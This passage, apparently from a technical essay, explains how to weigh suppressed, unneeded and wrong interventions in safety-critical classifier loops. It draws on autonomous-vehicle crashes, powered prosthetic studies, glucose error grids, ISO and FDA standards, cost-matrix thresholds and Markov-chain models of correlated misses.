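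Koopman argues that a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption to traffic, and that a car should not move after a crash until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath, is clear. He suggests that criticism of earlier incidents in which Cruise cars blocked streets may have encouraged the company to clear the road quickly. That is plausible, but it is an inference about Cruise's motives. The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The name is misleading, because the standard defines it as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which is not necessarily the lowest risk available.

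Doing nothing after the stop would have been better here than the action the software chose, but only because the car was already stationary. If the software had missed the collision completely and resumed the trip, it might have dragged her further. Whether a suppressed intervention is better than a wrong one depends on what the system does by default, as it does for an insulin pump.

The car's response to wheel slip limited the harm without identifying its cause. The software detected that the car was not moving as commanded and switched to a mode that slowed it to a stop. Otherwise, the pull-over might have continued for up to 30 metres. The car still took about five seconds to stop after the wheel first spun.

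Cruise later changed the collision software and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 16 million to 160 million kilometres. An error this rare is unlikely to show up in ordinary road testing, and the tenfold range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

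Cruise paid for the engineering review and released it with parts blacked out, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favourably as possible. It is also unclear from the published accounts which of the woman's injuries came from the Nissan, which from the Cruise car's first impact and which from the dragging. Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse, while Cruise said in its filing only that the pull-over "could increase risk of injury".

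### Powered legs: causing errors on purpose

Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and He Huang programmed a powered above-knee prosthetic leg to make many errors so that they could compare them, whereas investigators of a crash see one error in one situation. NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes the experiment, which involved five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations.

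The researchers made the leg switch to the settings for the wrong activity, using four types of error. They varied how long each error lasted and when in the stride it occurred, such as while the foot was on the ground or swinging forward. They then measured the wearers' balance and asked them how stable they felt.

Many errors had little effect. Wearers often did not notice errors that were short or occurred when the leg carried no weight. The effect on balance depended on the gait phase and on how much the error changed the mechanical work done by the knee.

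Mechanical work is the energy that the motor adds to or removes from the movement. For a joint, it is the turning force (torque) multiplied by the speed of rotation, added up over time:

work = ∫ torque × angular velocity dt

The mechanical work change is the work done with the error minus the work done without it. Suppose an error adds 20 newton metres of torque while the knee turns at 1 radian (about 57 degrees) a second. After a quarter of a second, the knee has done 5 joules of extra work, and after half a second, 10 joules. This is one reason longer errors disturb people more.

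Zhang, Liu and Huang used the results to define "critical errors", the recognition errors that disturb the wearer's balance and so affect safe and confident use of the leg. They proposed judging classifiers by these errors. Suppose one classifier makes 40 errors in 2,000 decisions, of which 2 are critical, and another makes 20 errors in the same number of decisions, of which 6 are critical. The second is more accurate (99% compared with 98%) but disturbs the wearer's balance three times as often.

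### The right mode at the wrong time

A powered prosthetic leg can also select the right settings too early or too late. Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) tested this in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* with five able-bodied people, who wore the leg on an adaptor, and two people with above-knee amputations. Each person made four types of transition between level ground and a ramp. The leg switched settings at one of ten points across two strides, and each person tried every combination three times, for 120 transitions per person.

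In the experiment, the leg could switch safely during a window of several gait phases, whereas earlier work had assumed that it must switch at one specific moment. For the able-bodied participants, the window ran from the end of the last step on the old surface, when both feet were on the ground, until the powered leg first touched the new surface. Switching outside the window disturbed balance, but everyone completed every transition without stopping. The deadline for this loop is therefore a stage of the stride, so the time available in seconds depends on walking speed.

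The measurements also show that the size of the work change is not enough to predict harm. When able-bodied participants walked onto an upward ramp and the leg switched late, the knee did about 0.007 joules per kilogram of body weight less work than it should have while that leg alone supported the body. This shortfall was outside the range that the researchers had earlier found tolerable. A shortfall more than ten times larger, 0.094 joules per kilogram, was within the tolerable range when it occurred as the leg began its swing.

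Wearers' reports were more sensitive than the balance measurements. Wearers reported feeling unstable whenever their measured body movement went outside its normal range, and sometimes when it looked normal. A count of critical errors based on the measurements alone would miss some of the errors that make people distrust the leg.

The study did not include stairs because the prototype knee could not bend far enough. Zhang and colleagues expect bad timing to be more dangerous on stairs, since it could make a person trip and fail to complete the transition. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* cites the top of a staircase as one place where a transition error can be especially destabilising. Neither study measured how often such errors lead to falls.

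### When the leg and the wearer respond differently

A stumble leaves less time for correction, and the leg has to select between actions that move the foot in different ways. People with two sound legs usually respond to a trip early in a step by bending the knee further and lifting the foot over the obstacle. If the trip comes late in the step, they usually put the foot down quickly and clear the obstacle with the next step. King, Eveld and colleagues (2026), in *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis*, built a powered knee that can assist with either response.

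After detecting a stumble, the software measures the angles of the thigh and shin for 20 milliseconds. If the movement departs from its normal path by at least 10 degrees in the direction that indicates strong forward motion, it selects the lifting response. Otherwise it selects the lowering response, except very early in the step, when the 10-degree requirement does not apply. The researchers chose this threshold to favour lowering and so reduce the number of cases in which a person starts to lift the foot and then gives up.

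Three people who normally used unpowered knees tested it on a treadmill while wearing a harness. Steel blocks tripped them at different points in their steps. A recovery counted as failed if the person fell or needed substantial support from the harness.

| Participant | Years using a prosthesis | Mismatches with the powered knee | Recovered with own unpowered knee | Recovered with powered knee |
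|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | None | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 27 | Most | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | 49 | Some | 100% | 50% |

A mismatch occurred when the knee selected the lifting response but the wearer abandoned it and put the foot down. All of participant 2's failed recoveries with the powered knee involved such a mismatch. Her foot stayed caught on the block, and she was slow to start the next step. Participant 3 failed mainly when tripped in the middle of a step. Mismatches, slow stepping and poor foot placement all contributed to his failures. He once cleared the block with the lifting response but fell several strides later.

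These mismatches are hard to call simple classification errors, because the software based its choice on how people with two sound legs respond and may have chosen correctly by that standard. Participant 2 was born with her limb difference and had probably never used the lifting response on that side. When a device shares control with its user, the right action depends partly on what the user is about to do, so a label based only on the physical situation can still trigger a wrong intervention.

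The unpowered knee is an imperfect guide to what would happen without powered intervention. The powered knee did not reduce failed recoveries overall, although it eliminated buckling and reduced how far all three people leaned forward after early trips. Participant 1's typical lean fell from 51 to 19 degrees. But the participants had worn their own knees every day for years and the powered knee for only a few hours. The numbers of trips were also uneven, with as few as three per person on the unpowered knee and at least 13 on the powered one. The results show that a response the wearer does not follow can go badly, but they do not show that it is worse than no response.

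### When each error is worse

Whether a suppressed or a wrong intervention did more harm depended on what would have happened over the next few seconds if the actuator had done nothing. In Tempe, a car was approaching a pedestrian at 70 km/h, so doing nothing led to a fatal impact. In San Francisco, the car had already stopped, so doing nothing would have left the woman where she was until someone could help.

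The cases suggest that a suppressed intervention is worse when the hazard will cause severe harm before a later decision, another safeguard or a person can prevent it. A wrong intervention seems worse when the person affected would be no worse off without it and the actuator applies force to their body or moves something heavy against it. The evidence comes from two crashes, which investigators studied because the outcomes were severe, and three small laboratory studies, so it doesn't show how often either error occurs.

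The difference between the wrong action and the right one also matters. In Tempe, braking for a "bicycle" would have protected the woman just as well as braking for a "pedestrian". In San Francisco, the choice was between staying still and moving, so confusing the classes reversed the action.

The ranking of errors by danger can change within a single episode. The dangerous error was failing to brake before the Cruise car hit the woman, but less than two seconds later it was moving the car at all. In a powered leg, the same wrong settings may go unnoticed while the foot is in the air but disturb the wearer's balance once it is on the ground. A designer therefore needs to rank the errors separately for each stage of an episode.

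## Put a cost on each error

Ranking the errors at each stage of an episode shows which is worse, but not by how much. The designer needs to know how much worse when the classifier is unsure, because the right action then depends on how a small chance of serious harm compares with a large chance of mild harm. A cost matrix shows this by listing the harm that each action does in each true state. The harm can be in any unit, such as days in hospital or points on an invented scale, as long as every entry uses the same one.

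The table has a row for each action rather than for each predicted class. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) likewise defines decisions as the actions that follow from a classifier's output, and these actions need not match the classes. The table can also include an action that no class triggers, such as rejecting the classifier's output, which has its own cost.

### Choose the action with the lowest expected cost

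Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the basic rule: choose the option with the lowest expected cost, using the probability of each class for the case at hand. For a mitigation loop, the expected cost of an action is its cost in each true state, weighted by the probability of that state:

expected cost of action *a* = sum of P(true state *x*) × cost(*a*, *x*) over every *x*

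The designer sets the costs in advance, and the classifier supplies new probabilities for each window. The expected-cost rule uses more of the classifier's output than the headset's class-to-action map does. The map gives the same blur to a wearer with scores of 0.47 for "medium" and 0.28 for "high" as to a wearer with 0.97 for "medium". The expected-cost rule could treat these two wearers differently.

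According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), acting on the most probable class is the best choice only when each class has its own action and every error costs the same. A designer who does this without writing a cost matrix is in effect assuming equal costs. An accuracy percentage also counts every error equally. Counting only the critical errors of a powered leg instead gives a cost of 1 to errors that disturb balance and 0 to the rest.

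### The threshold for a single intervention

When a loop has only one intervention, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the person needs the intervention, and give both correct outcomes a cost of 0. Intervening is a mistake only if the person does not need it, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × unneeded cost. Holding back is a mistake only if the person does need it, so its expected cost is *p* × suppressed cost. The loop should therefore intervene when

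(1 − *p*) × unneeded cost < *p* × suppressed cost

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > unneeded cost / (unneeded cost + suppressed cost)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the same formula with false positives and false negatives in place of unneeded and suppressed interventions. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. If an unneeded intervention costs 1 and a suppressed one costs 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. At that probability, about 99 of every 100 interventions are unneeded, but the loop should still intervene. A designer who finds this unacceptable probably doesn't believe that a suppressed intervention is 100 times as bad as an unneeded one.

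Even a correct action usually does some harm. A defibrillator's shock, for example, hurts even when it saves the patient's life. The formula still works if you measure each cost as the extra harm compared with the right action in the same state. Suppose a shock costs 5 whether or not the patient needs it, and leaving a dangerous rhythm untreated costs 1,000. The unneeded cost is 5, the suppressed cost is 1,000 − 5 = 995, and the threshold is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The costs can be in any unit. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, point out that the best decision stays the same if you multiply every cost by the same positive number or add the same amount to every cost.

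The formula depends on *p* being a real probability. Of all the windows to which the classifier gives 10%, about one in ten should need the intervention. Engineers call such a classifier calibrated. Softmax scores add up to 1 even when the classifier is not calibrated. At a threshold of 1%, a small error in *p* can change the decision. If the classifier gives 0.5% when the true chance is 2%, the loop does not intervene, and the expected cost is 2 (0.02 × 100), compared with 0.98 for intervening.

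Engineers can also find the threshold by trying many values on recorded data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), which describes a program for spotting malicious edits, reports that a threshold found this way gives a lower total cost in practice than the one from the formula. Engineers still need the two costs to calculate each total.

### When the most probable class gives the wrong action

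A threshold can't handle wrong interventions, which are possible only when there are at least two interventions to choose from. Suppose a patient may have condition A, condition B or neither, and each condition has its own treatment. The costs below are invented.

| Action | True A | True B | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Treat A | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Treat B | 30 | 0 | 2 |

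A suppressed intervention costs 10, a wrong one 30 and an unneeded one 2. The classifier gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and no condition 0.1. The expected costs are:

- Do nothing: 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Treat A: 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 2 = 12.2
- Treat B: 0.5 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 15.2

A is the most probable class, but treating A is worse than doing nothing. The patient almost certainly needs a treatment, but the loop should not give any because the right one is too uncertain.

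If the probabilities are 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.1 for no condition, doing nothing still costs 9, treating B costs 24.2 and treating A costs 3.2. Both sets of probabilities have A as the top class and a 90% chance that the patient needs treatment. They differ only in how the classifier divides that 90% between A and B.

A designer who merged A and B into one class, "needs treatment", would miss this. The two-class formula with costs of 2 and 10 gives a threshold of 17%, and 90% is far above it. The correct condition comes from comparing two rows of the table. Treating A beats doing nothing when

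30 × P(B) + 2 × P(none) < 10 × P(A) + 10 × P(B)

which simplifies to P(A) > 2 × P(B) + 0.2 × P(none). The rival condition counts ten times as heavily as the chance that nothing is wrong. In this example, work on the classifier should go into separating A from B before it goes into reducing false alarms.

The result depends on the wrong treatment being worse than no treatment. If both cost 10, treating A would cost 4.2 in the first case and would be the best action. A designer therefore needs separate costs for suppressed and wrong interventions.

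### What the standards contribute

The costs so far are invented. Real ones have to come from studying what each error does to people, and safety standards describe how to organise that work. The main standard for medical devices, ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and keep checking the controls for as long as the device is in use.

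Both parts of that definition matter to a cost matrix, because an error doesn't always lead to the worst outcome. Each entry is the average cost of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a suppressed intervention ends in a serious injury in 2% of cases and in discomfort in the other 98%. If the designer scores the injury at 1,000 and the discomfort at 1, the error's cost is 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 1, or about 21.

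The standard leaves the scores to manufacturers, who must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but ISO specifies no acceptable level. The standard's introduction explains that patients, doctors, companies and governments can value the same risk differently, and that people's view of a risk also depends on whether it seems involuntary, avoidable or aimed at a vulnerable group. Two careful manufacturers could therefore follow the standard and produce different matrices for the same device.

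Car makers use a more structured method. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, which is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, which is how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm.

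A table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into a requirement for ordinary quality management only. When each rating is at least 1, using the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers: a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. For example, a failure to brake that could kill someone (S3) in a common situation (E4) is rated D if nobody can step in (C3) and C if a driver normally could (C2).

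A designer can't use these ratings directly in a cost matrix because they are ranks. S3 is worse than S1, but not necessarily three times as bad. Lowering the cost of a dangerous state because exposure to it is rare would also count its rarity twice, since the classifier's probabilities already reflect how likely it is.

Exposure belongs in the cost when it concerns something the classifier doesn't report, such as whether a lorry is close behind. Unneeded braking is nearly harmless on an empty road and dangerous with a lorry close behind. If it costs 1 on the empty road and 20 with the lorry, and a lorry is close behind 10% of the time, its average cost is 2.9. A car with a rear sensor can do better by using a separate cost for each case, an approach that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes. If suppressing needed braking costs 100, the car should brake when the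 probability that braking is needed exceeds about 1% on the empty road and 17% with the lorry behind.

A more basic limit of ISO 26262 is that the part covering this rating, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), deals with hazards from malfunctions and excludes the normal performance of the electronics. A classifier that mislabels a pedestrian while every component works as designed has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), fills this gap. It covers hazards that arise when a working system's specification or performance is inadequate, and it explicitly includes emergency intervention systems. Uber's software in Tempe, for example, was inadequately specified because it did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a car maker has to assess doctored sensor data, like that in the headset attack, by other means.

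The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives more specific advice on devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response, such as insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It describes the harm from these devices as too much or too little treatment, either briefly or for as long as the patient uses the device, and recommends ISO 14971 for managing the risks.

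The guidance sorts the causes of hazards into patient, device and use. Patient-related causes affect a cost matrix most directly. People respond differently to the same dose, and one person's response changes with illness, meals, other drugs and the time of day. The FDA wants manufacturers to determine the range of these differences under normal and worst-case conditions. A single matrix for all patients would give the wrong costs for some, so a pump for small children may need a different matrix from a pump for adults.

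The guidance contains no specific recommendations on machine learning. It states that manufacturers who use machine learning should discuss their design and test plans with the agency. The developer of a neural-network controller can use the guidance's list of hazards, but the guidance provides no method for assigning costs to the network's errors.

### Glucose error grids

Diabetes care has gone further than most fields in judging errors by their consequences. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, a 2026 review, separates analytical accuracy (how close a reading is to the true value) from clinical accuracy (how the error affects treatment). Specialists judge clinical accuracy with an error grid, a chart with the true glucose value on one axis and the measured value on the other. Each point belongs to a risk zone, so the grid serves as a cost matrix with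 hundreds of rows and columns.

The best-known grid is Clarke's, from 1987. *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2025) and *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* both describe its five zones. The examples in the table are in milligrams per decilitre, where values below about 70 are low and values above about 180 are high.

| Zone | True value | Measured value | Likely result | Type of error |
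|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | Right treatment | None that matters |
| B | 100 | 130 | No harmful change in treatment | None that matters |
| C | 120 | 250 | Insulin for a high that isn't there | Unneeded |
| D | 50 | 120 | No treatment for a dangerous low | Suppressed |
| E | 50 | 250 | Insulin when the person needs sugar | Wrong |

The last three zones correspond to unneeded, suppressed and wrong interventions, in rising order of danger. The invented costs of 2, 10 and 30 for conditions A and B follow the same order. In diabetes, a wrong intervention is more dangerous than a suppressed one because insulin given during a low pushes glucose down further, while a missed low can still be corrected by the body or caught at the next reading.

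Later grids replaced the judgement of a few specialists with surveys of many. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* describes one such grid for children with congenital hyperinsulinism, whose bodies make too much insulin. Specialists at the UK's centres for the condition rated the risk of various gaps between the readings of a continuous monitor and a fingertip blood test as none, slight, moderate or severe. The researchers then divided both axes into 100 steps and averaged the ratings for each of the 10,000 combinations. Designers of other systems could copy this method, since asking a doctor how bad a particular mistake would be is easier than asking for a complete table of costs.

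The newest general grid comes from the Diabetes Technology Society. Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues published it in October 2024, with the help of 89 experts, in *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*. They smoothed the borders between the zones of a 2014 grid and made the five zones the same for fingertip meters and continuous monitors. According to Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025), the FDA had asked for the 2014 grid so it could judge how dangerous inaccurate products were when companies recalled them.

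The new grid comes with a second table for trends, which rates how well a monitor reports the speed at which glucose is changing. Healio reports that greatly overstating a rise counts as extreme risk, while greatly understating it counts as high risk. The likely reason is that someone who believes their glucose is shooting up may take insulin they don't need. A loop that acts on forecasts depends on trends, so this table may matter more to the loop's designer than the main grid.

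Grids can also produce a single score. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* uses the 2014 grid to give each prediction a risk from 0 to 4 and averages the results. One prediction with a risk of 4 then counts as much as four with a risk of 1. But the experts only ranked the risks, and few would consider four slight risks as bad as one extreme risk. The upper ratings probably need to be much further apart to be used as costs.

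Another common summary is the share of readings in zone A. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) uses it to judge a forecasting model on the new grid. The share is easy to compare, but it doesn't show how serious the errors outside zone A are. Two monitors can both have 90% of their readings in zone A, with the other 10% in zone B for one monitor and in zone E for the other. Klonoff and colleagues also found that the zone A share closely follows the average percentage error, an ordinary accuracy measure, so the share alone adds little information about consequences.

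A grid is valid only for the people it was designed for. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* tested meters for newborns, for whom no one has made a grid. Its researchers used an adult grid and warned that it may not reflect the accuracy newborns need.

### Sensors that read falsely low

Diabetes researchers widely consider a falsely high glucose reading more dangerous than a falsely low one, because it can hide low blood sugar or prompt someone to take insulin during it. *Machine learning-based glucose prediction*, for example, treats its model's tendency to underestimate glucose as the safer error. But falsely low readings can also do serious harm, as a fault in a widely used sensor shows.

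In November 2025, Abbott wrote to customers about certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which people wear on the skin to measure glucose continuously. Internal testing had found that some gave falsely low readings. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported about 3 million affected sensors. By 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to an early alert from the FDA. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* listed 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. In February 2026, the agency placed the recall in its most serious class.

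According to the notice, the falsely low readings could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate, or to skip or delay insulin. This one fault can cause three kinds of error, depending on the true glucose level. If glucose is normal but reads as low, the person may eat sugar they don't need, which is an unneeded intervention. If it is high but reads as normal, they may skip a dose of insulin they need, which is a suppressed intervention. If it is high but reads as low, they may eat sugar when they need insulin, which is a wrong intervention.

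The FDA also refers to incorrect readings "over an extended period", but an error grid doesn't account for duration. Suppose a sensor shows 170 when the true value is 230. On Clarke's grid, that reading falls in zone B, a benign error. But a person who takes too little insulin after every such reading for two weeks is in much more danger than any single point on the grid suggests. A designer who takes costs from a grid should add a separate cost for persistent errors.

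The injury counts come from reports of harm associated with the fault, which do not establish that the sensor caused each injury. The notice also does not separate people who chose their own doses from people whose pumps acted on the readings. It does show that patients used these sensors with automatic insulin pumps, because it refers them to the pump's manual for instructions on finding the sensor's serial number.

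The counts also can't show whether falsely low or falsely high readings are worse. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* concerns other Libre 3 sensors that read falsely high, and the agency put that recall in its most serious class too. Both errors can kill, and recall classes are too coarse to rank them.

### Distrust and over-reliance

Some of the harm from an error comes later, through its effect on how people use the system. A driver whose car brakes for shadows may switch off the automatic braking, and then the car won't brake on its own when a pedestrian steps out. The harm from the unneeded braking therefore includes the crashes the system would have prevented after that, as well as the initial jolt.

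A designer can add this to the matrix:

total unneeded cost = direct cost + P(switching off) × value of the lost protection

Suppose an unneeded intervention has a direct cost of 1 and a 0.5% chance of making the person switch the system off for good. If the system would otherwise have prevented four more harms of 100 each, the lost protection is worth 400. The indirect cost from lost trust is then 0.5% of 400, or 2, which is twice the direct cost. The total cost of 3 raises the threshold for intervening from about 1% to 3/103, or 2.9%.

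This calculation is weakest in its estimate of the chance that people switch the system off. That chance probably rises with repeated false alarms, since the tenth in a week is likely to annoy people more than the first. It also varies between systems. A headset wearer can quit in a second, but a patient can't switch off an implanted defibrillator. A painful, unneeded shock may still leave the patient afraid of the next one. People may also keep a system running but stop relying on it, as the caregivers of the boy with the false low readings did.

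Too much trust has a cost as well, and it falls on the other side of the formula. The FDA asks manufacturers of closed-loop devices to consider four effects on users:

- complacency, or watching the device less because it seems reliable;
- automation bias, or believing its information without checking;
- reduced awareness of the patient's condition;
- loss of the skill needed to take over.

Each of these raises the cost of a suppressed intervention. If that cost rises from 100 to 150 in the example, the threshold falls again, from 2.9% to 2.0%.

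Lowering the threshold can cause both distrust and over-reliance. It produces more false alarms, which erode trust, but also fewer missed hazards, which encourages people to stop watching. A designer will set the threshold too high by considering only distrust, or too low by considering only over-reliance.

### If the costs are guesses

One objection is that nobody has measured how many unnecessary shocks are as bad as one death, and a threshold of 0.99% looks much more precise than the guesses behind it. A company could also choose its costs to justify the threshold it already wanted.

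The costs are imprecise, as the objection says, but leaving them out still involves a guess. Acting on the most probable class assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is clearly false for a defibrillator or a car. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking also implied a judgement about how bad unneeded braking is compared with missing a pedestrian. Writing the costs in a matrix at least lets other people see and dispute them.

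The designer also doesn't need exact numbers, only enough precision to know whether the decision would change. With one intervention, only the ratio of the two costs matters. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* handles an uncertain ratio by calculating the threshold for every value from 1 to 50. In a safety system, suppose experts agree only that a suppressed intervention is between 50 and 200 times as bad as an unneeded one. The threshold for intervening then lies between 0.5% and 2%. Whichever expert is right, the system should intervene at a probability of 10% and hold back at 0.1%. The disagreement matters only when the probability is between 0.5% and 2%.

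Rearranging the formula lets experts judge whether the cost ratio exceeds a threshold, which is easier than estimating the ratio itself. At probability *p*, acting is right if the ratio of suppressed cost to unneeded cost is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 9 when *p* = 10%. A doctor may not know whether missing a dangerous rhythm is 80 or 300 times as bad as an unneeded shock, but may be quite sure that it is more than 9 times as bad.

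The same test works for the patient with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for neither. The cost of the wrong treatment was 30, but suppose the plausible range is 10 to 50. The expected cost of treating A is 0.4 times the cost of the wrong treatment, plus 0.2. The expected cost of doing nothing is 9 across the whole range.

| Cost of the wrong treatment | Do nothing | Treat A | Better action |
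|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.2 | Treat A |
| 22 | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 30 | 9 | 12.2 | Do nothing |
| 50 | 9 | 20.2 | Do nothing |

Here the decision does change within the range, at 22, so the designer knows which number to study further. If the loop has to go into use before that number is settled, the table favours doing nothing, which costs at most 4.8 more than the better action, while treating A could cost 11.2 more. It favours doing nothing less strongly than the original figure of 30 did.

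Testing a range of costs can't settle a disagreement about values. A rear-end collision hurts the people in the car behind, while failing to detect a pedestrian hurts someone outside both cars, and no measurement can determine how much each should count. An average can also hide an outcome that people would refuse outright, because enough small benefits will always outweigh a rare death. A designer can deal with this by setting a limit that holds whatever the expected cost. Koopman's rule about when a car may move after a crash is one such limit, and applies however small the calculated chance that someone is under the car.

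## Work out the risk over a whole episode

A cost matrix assigns a cost to a single error, but a mitigation loop makes many decisions in one episode, such as an approach to a pedestrian or a quiet hour on a motorway. A classifier that misses 10% of windows doesn't necessarily miss 10% of hazards, and one that raises a false alarm in 0.1% of windows can do so at least once in almost every hour of driving. The designer has to work out how errors combine over an episode before using the costs.

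### From one decision to many

Suppose a loop has three windows to detect a hazard before the deadline, and one detection is enough to trigger the intervention. The classifier misses the hazard in 10% of windows. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If whatever hides the hazard in the first window also hides it in the other two, the misses are fully correlated and the chance stays at 10%. The error rate per decision is the same in both cases, but the intervention fails to trigger 100 times as often in the second.

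False alarms accumulate over repeated decisions. A classifier that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour, so a 0.1% false alarm rate causes an average of 3.6 unneeded interventions an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in an hour is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 97%. If the hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours, the system makes about 3,600 unneeded interventions for every needed one. Keeping the chance of any unneeded intervention in an hour to 1% would take a false alarm rate of about 2.8 in a million. Requiring several positive windows in a row lowers the rate but delays the response.

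Correlation between false alarms makes a disturbed hour less likely. If false alarms come in runs of ten, the average is still 3.6 an hour, but there are only 0.36 runs an hour, and the chance of a disturbed hour falls to about 30%. Each disturbance lasts longer, so the designer has to decide whether the cost matrix applies to each window or to each run.

Some correlation between errors is almost unavoidable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Its miss rate is therefore how often it meets inputs it gets wrong. A rate of 10% could mean that it misses one image in ten of every pedestrian, or every image of one pedestrian in ten. In Tempe, for example, the same design flaw affected every label Uber's software gave the woman.

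Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss about 2 signs in 10,000, and it has 12 images in which to detect each sign. If a single detection were enough and the misses were independent, the network could miss 49% of images and still meet the target, since 0.49¹² is about 0.0002. If the misses were fully correlated, it could miss no more than 0.02% of images.

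The designer can't count on anything near 49%, because the 12 images are taken about a tenth of a second apart and look much alike. Pai assumes that the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second, the camera must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the aircraft brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At top speed, reacting and stopping take about 66 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

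### Model runs of misses with a Markov chain

Most real loops lie between independence and full correlation, and a Markov chain can describe them. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each other state or staying put at the next step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

The simplest Markov chain for a classifier has two states, "detected" and "missed". In the table, the overall miss rate stays at 10% while the chance that a miss is followed by another varies. The chance of missing three windows in a row is 10% times the square of that chance.

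| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Chance of missing all three windows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 windows | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 windows | 2.5% |
| 70% | 3.3 windows | 4.9% |
| 90% | 10 windows | 8.1% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | The whole episode | 10% |

A confusion matrix doesn't contain the figures in the first column. Engineers have to get them from recordings kept in their original order, by counting how often one miss follows another.

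Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a two-state chain to make a simulated car lose sight of the vehicle in front. They separately set the share of time the car detected the vehicle and the average length of each gap in detection, which ranged up to 10 seconds. When the gaps were short, the car could avoid a collision even if it detected the vehicle only a small share of the time. A later model, *PEM* (2023), uses a separate chain for each position around the car and each level of occlusion, since a half-hidden object is likely to stay half-hidden for a while.

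### Turn the confusion matrix into a chain

These chains describe only the classifier. Badithela and colleagues add the controller, so the chain describes what the car does and gives the probability that the car meets a safety requirement.

In the pedestrian example, the road has 65 cells and the stretch of pavement is next to cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 for a pedestrian but not for another object or empty pavement, and it must never stop earlier. The car's state is its cell and its speed. At each step it moves forward by as many cells as its speed, and it can change its speed by at most 1.

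The classifier labels the pavement at every step, with these probabilities:

| True scene | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled object | Labelled empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The controller treats the latest label as true. For "empty" it speeds up to the maximum, for "object" it slows to a speed of 1 and carries on, and for "pedestrian" it follows a plan that stops the car in cell 56. The algorithm builds the chain as follows:

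1. Fix the true scene, for example a pedestrian.
2. Take one state of the car, such as cell 1 at a speed of 10.
3. For each possible label, find the state to which the controller would take the car next.
4. Add the probability of that label to the probability of that move.
5. Repeat for every state of the car.

When the car is in cell 1 at the maximum speed of 10, it slows to 9 if the label is "pedestrian" or "object" and stays at 10 if the label is "empty". It therefore slows with probability 12/15 and holds its speed with probability 3/15. Once the chain is complete, a program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that meet the requirement.

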